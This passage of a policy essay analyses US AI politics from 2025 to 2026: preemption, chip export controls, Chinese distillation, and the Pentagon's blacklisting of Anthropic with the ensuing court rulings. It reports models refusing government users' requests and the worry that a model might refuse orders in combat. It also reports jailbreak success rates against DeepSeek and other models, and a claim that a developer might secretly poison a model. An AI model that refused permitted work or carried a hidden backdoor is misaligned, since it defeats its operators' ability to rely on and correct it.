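If preemption takes effect when the president signs the bill but the federal duties wait for an agency to write rules, developers will for a time be subject to neither the preempted state laws nor the new federal ones. An administration that dislikes the duties could prolong that period, as the unfinished reporting rule under Biden's order suggests. A bill that looks like a fair exchange can therefore work like the 2025 moratorium.

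A September draft in the Senate went further in some ways. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block dangerous models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The first two provisions resemble SB 1047, which most developers had fought. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. Anthropic also published its own federal bill in September.

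The Democrats won both chambers in those elections and take control in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trahan plans to pursue independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability for the harm they cause. Zoe Lofgren, who led the congressional Democrats' objections to SB 1047 in 2024, hopes to chair the House Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations". Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Investors who believed the barrier thesis should have expected stricter rules to help the established companies. But investors also worried that spending on AI would not pay off, so the fall is only weak evidence that they rejected the thesis.

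Trump remains the main obstacle to mandatory federal rules. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for them, and before the elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. Until one side succeeds, state laws remain the main binding rules in the United States written for frontier safety, and the companies that wanted a single federal standard have neither that standard nor preemption of state laws.

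## 2025 and 2026: rivalry with China, chip export controls and open-weight models

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, arguing partly that they would slow American developers while Chinese developers ignored them. It also cited the rivalry with China to argue for looser copyright rules, faster government purchasing and limits on Chinese competitors. This kind of argument did not always get developers what they wanted. Anthropic said that national security required selling fewer AI chips to China, but Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, argued that it required selling more.

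The government had begun restricting these chips before most developers took any position on them. On 7 October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT appeared, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just within the limits. The bureau tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new ones.

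### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in March 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model about as good as several American ones. The next month the White House invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan.

In its reply, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. All five groups of OpenAI's proposals mention China. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data and American ones have no fair-use right to copyrighted work. It made similar arguments for public finance for data centres and faster security clearances.

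OpenAI suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to exclude Huawei's chips and Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks" to use American technology, but it did not propose to stop Americans from downloading R1. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. A company that runs the open model on its own computers need not send any data to China, so OpenAI's privacy argument applies to the service, and only its argument about manipulation applies to the downloaded model.

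The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) describes OpenAI's filing as playing "the geopolitical card" against a competitor, as others had done against Huawei and TikTok. But members of Congress had proposed restrictions before OpenAI did. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January to ban imports of Chinese AI, and House members of both parties proposed in February to keep DeepSeek off federal devices.

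Anthropic (2025) concentrated on chips. It asked the government to control exports of the H20, to require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements before hosting more than 50,000 American chips, and to give the export bureau more money for enforcement. It had also tested R1, which answered most of its questions about biological weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not have capabilities that threatened national security. It did not ask for a ban, but concluded that the government should be able to test such models quickly.

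The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, met some of these requests.

| Request | Asked by | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risky Chinese models out of data centres in friendly countries | OpenAI | No ban; CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship, backdoors and other risks |
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules |
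| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Not addressed |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | Not addressed |
| Stop chip smuggling | Anthropic | Location checks on chips and closer monitoring abroad |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Both | Yes, led by CAISI |

Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* notes that Trump himself made the argument about China and copyright when he launched the plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's submission, and repeated its call for strict export controls. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, since security testing and action against smuggling had wide support outside the industry.

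The plan also favoured open-weight models. It said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become standards around the world, and it recommended helping small businesses adopt them. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had long wanted such support. OpenAI had told the White House that the country needed both open and closed models, and it released two open-weight models in August. If closed developers were using fear of China to shut out open rivals, the same fear led the White House to support open models instead.

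### The withdrawal of the diffusion rule

In his last week in office, Biden had issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained cut off. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' parameters, but not those of open-weight models. In endorsing the rule, Anthropic was therefore supporting controls on its own products as well as Nvidia's.

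OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move many more countries into the top one and abolish the caps. Anthropic wanted the rule kept and tightened. Orders of fewer than 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, could then go to middle-tier countries without review, which Anthropic thought would help smugglers. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, restated the company's case and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales".

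Nvidia argued that the rule would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia had asked for this, but so had Microsoft, Oracle and foreign governments that resented their place in the middle tier, and Trump was already undoing much of what Biden had done. These other factors are enough to explain the decision without Nvidia's influence.

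### The H20 and the H200

The dispute over the H20 was about how to measure a chip's performance. The export bureau multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, and for the H20 only 148 × 16 = 2,368. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model produces text. Anthropic argued that memory speed had become important for training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones, so a chip that is poor at initial training can still be used to improve a model.

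| | Processing score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling in the rule of January 2026 | 21,000 | 6.5 |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Anthropic had asked for this a month earlier, but members of Congress from both parties had done so even earlier. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company said that the government would grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

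Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia similarly argued that if Chinese engineers wrote their software for Huawei's chips, Huawei would gain customers, revenue and experience, and might later compete with Nvidia everywhere. China's government discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which suggests that it saw dependence as a danger.

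Lutnick's defence does not apply to the H200, whose processing score is almost seven times the H20's. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% share. At Davos the next month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, and now they would judge each application separately. A seller had to certify that:

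- exports would not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for American orders
- shipments to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers
- the buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips

American AI developers benefited from the first two conditions, which gave them priority over Chinese buyers. The laboratory test also brought the chips into the United States, where a tariff that Trump imposed the same week let the government collect its 25%. That payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, which suggests that revenue influenced the decision, although Nvidia paid the money and the Treasury received it.

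The bureau exempted the rule from one of Trump's deregulation orders on the ground that "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". This is an odd way to describe a rule that lets China buy better chips, though officials may have believed it if they accepted Nvidia's argument about dependence. The law let the bureau issue the rule without inviting public comment, so nobody outside the government had a formal chance to challenge this reasoning before the rule took effect.

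Licensing records show how much Nvidia and its competitor AMD then obtained. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman released the records in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). According to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested by 11 May 2026. Four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) accounted for at least 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%.

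At the price implied by Anthropic's figure for the H100, the approved chips would be worth

879,868 × ($40 million ÷ 1,700) ≈ $21 billion

That is about a hundred times the ceiling of each developer's 2025 Pentagon contract. Approval does not guarantee a sale, and the bureau approved only about a quarter of what the companies wanted, so it had not simply let them set policy. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

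### How policy tightened in November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out in 2025 that a data centre in Malaysia could legally install a large cluster of Nvidia's newest chips, called Blackwell, and rent it to almost anyone. The Action Plan did not address this.

Officials closed much of the gap only after a scandal. In November 2026 Huang resigned amid allegations of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected her of spying for China, and the government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. Huang was chief executive again by the end of the month, after Trump vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning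 From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

On 16 November, within days of the resignation, the export bureau filed a rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two of its main provisions. Data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips, and exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirement for those five countries. This helps American cloud companies compete with local ones, but the US government can also police American companies more easily.

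The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

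The timing is some of the best evidence in this dispute. People had known about the rental gap for more than a year, and Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal calling the rule "long-awaited". When Nvidia's standing fell, officials outside the Commerce Department acted within days, which suggests the company's influence had been delaying the rule. But the scandal also brought new information about diversion, which would have been a good reason to act whatever Nvidia's standing at the White House.

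It also made Anthropic's warnings about smuggling look more credible. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that he testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. The two statements are compatible if he learned of it later that year. Chris McGuire, the council's expert, complained that Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

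In early December 2026 the government could still license sales of H200 chips to China, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Bessent said that the "proper chip restrictions are in place", but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and leave H200 sales to case-by-case decisions.

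### Complaints about distillation

American developers also accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was getting around OpenAI's access restrictions to do this. Anthropic then said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called this a further reason for chip controls, arguing that distillation on that scale needs advanced chips.

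In April Kratsios, the White House science director, sent agencies a memorandum accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He said the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the offenders accountable. China rejected the accusation. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic had asked for channels to share intelligence about threats, so on this subject it got something close to its request.

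Critics found it hypocritical for companies that had trained on other people's books and articles to complain about copying. The criticism applies more clearly to OpenAI, whose March 2025 filing defended training on copyrighted work and accused China of disregarding intellectual property. Reading published text is different from using false accounts to break a contract, but that difference does not settle whether the copying threatens the public or only the developers' sales. Anthropic argued that it poses a risk to the public because a distilled model may keep the original's abilities and lose its safeguards. Officials could test that claim without relying on Anthropic.

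### Who gains from restrictions, and the security evidence

Stigler listed measures against substitute products among the favours an industry seeks from the state, and a free Chinese model is a substitute for a paid American one. If governments restricted DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain customers, and so would American developers of open-weight models, including Meta. Start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models would be worse off. Limits on chip exports to China would also help American developers, by slowing Chinese rivals and leaving more chips for everyone else.

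Anthropic's conduct is at least consistent with its stated reason. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. A company could still give up that revenue for the sake of its reputation in Washington.

Security evidence from sources other than DeepSeek's American competitors is mixed. OpenAI's filing linked to a January 2025 test in which the network company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them, but the attacks also succeeded 86% of the time against OpenAI's own GPT-4o and 96% of the time against Meta's largest Llama model. OpenAI left out the results for those two models.

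CAISI's tests that September found a wider gap. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In November the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary conditions and 27% when the prompt mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of political training. None of the three tests found a deliberately planted backdoor.

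These are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's models out of power stations and government offices, but much weaker reasons for a ban based on nationality, since an American open-weight model did almost as badly in Cisco's test. Requiring every model to pass the same security test before being used in sensitive work would serve the stated purpose. Beyond that, a ban on Chinese models would mainly benefit their American competitors, much as the extra cost of the oil quotas went to refiners.

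### What Anthropic's defeat implies

For most of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic lost to Nvidia on chip export controls. Its win on the H20 chip lasted three months, and it lost on the diffusion rule and the H200 chip. Officials moved back towards its position only in November 2026, and a scandal explains the shift better than anything Anthropic did.

OpenAI's request about Chinese models fits the barrier thesis, which predicts that a leading developer will cite danger to support limits on a cheaper, open rival. It is not an example of capture, because the White House tested Chinese models and promoted open ones instead of banning either. Although the request's failure does not show that OpenAI's motives were pure, it shows that a developer's warnings were not enough to produce a barrier, even when the rival was Chinese and both political parties were eager to look tough.

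The weak-rules thesis has much stronger support here, but its main example is Nvidia. Nvidia, which had access to the president, asked for looser controls and got them through a rule that skipped public comment and was worth billions of dollars to the company. It falls within the thesis because it invests in several frontier developers, but two of the leading developers wanted to keep advanced chips from China. There is also no proof that the public lost. If Nvidia is right that sales slow down Huawei, the looser rule may have benefited both the country and the company.

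Anthropic had former security officials on its staff and a security argument that much of Congress accepted, but it still lost to a chip seller over chip exports. That is hard to reconcile with the security-alliance thesis, as is the fact that the Treasury had to write the Commerce Department's rule. Cooperation on distillation fits the thesis better, since developers supplied the accusations and the White House offered them intelligence in return. Still, that relationship did not protect Anthropic from an export directive that targeted its own models later in 2026.

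## 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the move as unprecedented.

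Anthropic sued in two courts. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the emails, memos and sworn statements that the two sides filed.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for security agencies, had looser rules than the public version. By January 2026 its rules allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

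In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened to Pentagon staff in December with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

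Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. For example, an agency can buy commercial records of people's movements, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles of individuals. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

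### Hegseth's ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as too dangerous to use. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

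Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

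Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, had also written the risk assessment behind it, which called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning the notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

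OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The deal covered the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI accepted the wording about all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances.

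Critics who read the contract excerpts that OpenAI published found the limits weaker than the summary suggested. The clause on weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it seemed to add little to rules that the Pentagon could rewrite. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed. A few days later, Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI and the Pentagon also added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Critics objected to the word "intentional" because agencies have long collected Americans' communications incidentally while watching foreigners. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the deal.

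In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and claimed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, so he had an obvious reason to disparage the deal. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not have designated Anthropic, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

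OpenAI and Anthropic said they opposed much the same uses, but they differed over who would define those uses. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract, while OpenAI relied mainly on existing law and technical controls. If OpenAI described those controls accurately, it had more practical power to stop an operation than Anthropic did. OpenAI could adjust filters running in a cloud, but Anthropic had no access to a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. It therefore seems unlikely that the Pentagon preferred OpenAI mainly because it feared a supplier would switch off its model.

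### A power meant for saboteurs

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the military code, because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the equipment it bought. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed the threats as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. A typical case would be a foreign chipmaker that hid malicious code in a component.

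A company accused under section 3252 gets fewer chances to defend itself than a contractor facing ordinary debarment, since most saboteurs are foreign and have no right to a hearing. Congress imposed other safeguards instead. The secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

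The other law, section 4713 of the procurement code, dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but its head can postpone both for urgent national security reasons. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that agencies rarely use this law and that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

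### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, five months after she had temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Trump's ban, Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond before punishing it. She rejected only Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

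She based her finding about motive partly on the government's own words. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon had previously used Claude under the same two limits, praising it and granting high security clearances, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

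The government's technical case weakened as the lawsuit went on. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static and that the company can't access, monitor or change it. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that the only concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust based on its public statements.

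She also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards in section 3252. His letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from the man negotiating the contract instead of the intelligence under secretary. The government conceded that no law supported the order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and it allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

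### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

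In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

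Lin had looked at the same incidents and thought them trivial. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These facts make it less likely that Claude would fail in combat, but they don't rule it out. The majority thought that judging such risks was Hegseth's job, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

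Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The disagreement is about how broadly to read "otherwise manipulate" in that definition. If the phrase is read in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", it does not cover a restriction that a supplier openly announces. If it covers any design choice that could deny the government a use of the product, nearly every AI developer qualifies as a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

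CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of uncertainty for contractors. Fifteen individuals and groups had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google and a group of retired senior officers. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government.

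### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures reviewed | Designation, Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
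| Chance to respond | Unlawfully denied | Fair |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713, so Lin could not rule on that designation. The D.C. Circuit's decisions don't bind a court in California. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude to write advertisements for its civilian planes but not in software for a fighter jet.

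The second ruling may have a wider effect in practice. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Lin said Hegseth could not order contractors to do this, but those who follow the lawyers' advice may do so voluntarily.

The two results can coexist because the statutes differ, but the courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted. I find Lin's account of his motive more convincing, because the Pentagon kept negotiating with a company it had just called a threat. The majority has a better argument on deference, since Congress wrote section 4713 more broadly and left urgent decisions to the secretary.

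On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. That month, Samuel Morse argued in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that observers expected the government to appeal Lin's decision.

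### Agencies that left and agencies that stayed

Most agencies obeyed Trump's order within days. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic test whether Claude would reveal nuclear secrets, sent the company stop-work orders. The dispute over weapons and surveillance thus disrupted Anthropic's work with the agency best able to judge one of the worst risks from its models.

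But the break was far from complete. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it too.

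Lin had already blocked the section 3252 designation by then, but the one under section 4713 was still in force. The NSA, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, was apparently adopting the company's most powerful model. A defender of Hegseth could reasonably say that using a model to find flaws in software is safer than relying on it in battle, but Hegseth had not made that distinction when he excluded the whole company.

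### Who should set limits on military use?

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations, just as a company that makes missiles does not choose their targets. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and the secretary answers to both, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful operations, the armed forces would have to fight under private rules that differed from product to product.

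In practice, commanders need to know that the tools they plan around will work, and people could die if a model refuses an order in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for the company's answer. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was also a "very real prospect of new red lines". Cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would not have solved the problem if other contractors had built Claude into their products.

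I think this is a strong argument for insisting on the clause and for buying elsewhere if a company refuses it. The telephone exception is the most damaging part for Anthropic. Under a fixed prohibition, commanders know in advance what they can't do with a product, but granting exceptions case by case would have involved Anthropic in particular operations, even if it meant the offer as a concession.

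The argument is much weaker as a case for the designation. Anthropic could not veto a military action, because it could only withhold its own product and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. His need for a six-month phase-out shows that he depended on Claude in the short term, but Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic would not have made any military system more reliable.

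The Pentagon thinks it is enough to require that uses be lawful, but much surveillance is secret, so the officials who want to carry it out often decide whether it is legal, and few people can challenge them. Anthropic's alternative depends on the judgment of one company's executives, who could change their minds or lose the contract to a less scrupulous company. Congress could write the two limits into law or openly reject them, and its decision would bind all suppliers and future defense secretaries.

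### Who gained

The dispute is a very poor example of agencies serving a developer. Anthropic had the clearance, a share of the Pentagon's 2025 awards and former security officials on its payroll, yet Trump cut it off in a single social media post. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million Pentagon agreement, and a company that cared only about money would have signed. The estimate served Anthropic's case, but the government did not rebut it.

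Anthropic gained something from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and the company's reputation for caution is part of its appeal to customers. But Anthropic could not have counted on enough new customers to make up for the business it stood to lose.

The episode gives more support to a different version of the security-alliance thesis, in which agencies choose suppliers who accept their terms. Hegseth wrote one clause for all AI contracts, made an example of the company that resisted, and had a replacement the same day. OpenAI gained a classified contract and no longer had Anthropic as a competitor for it. Rivals also gained business outside defence. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

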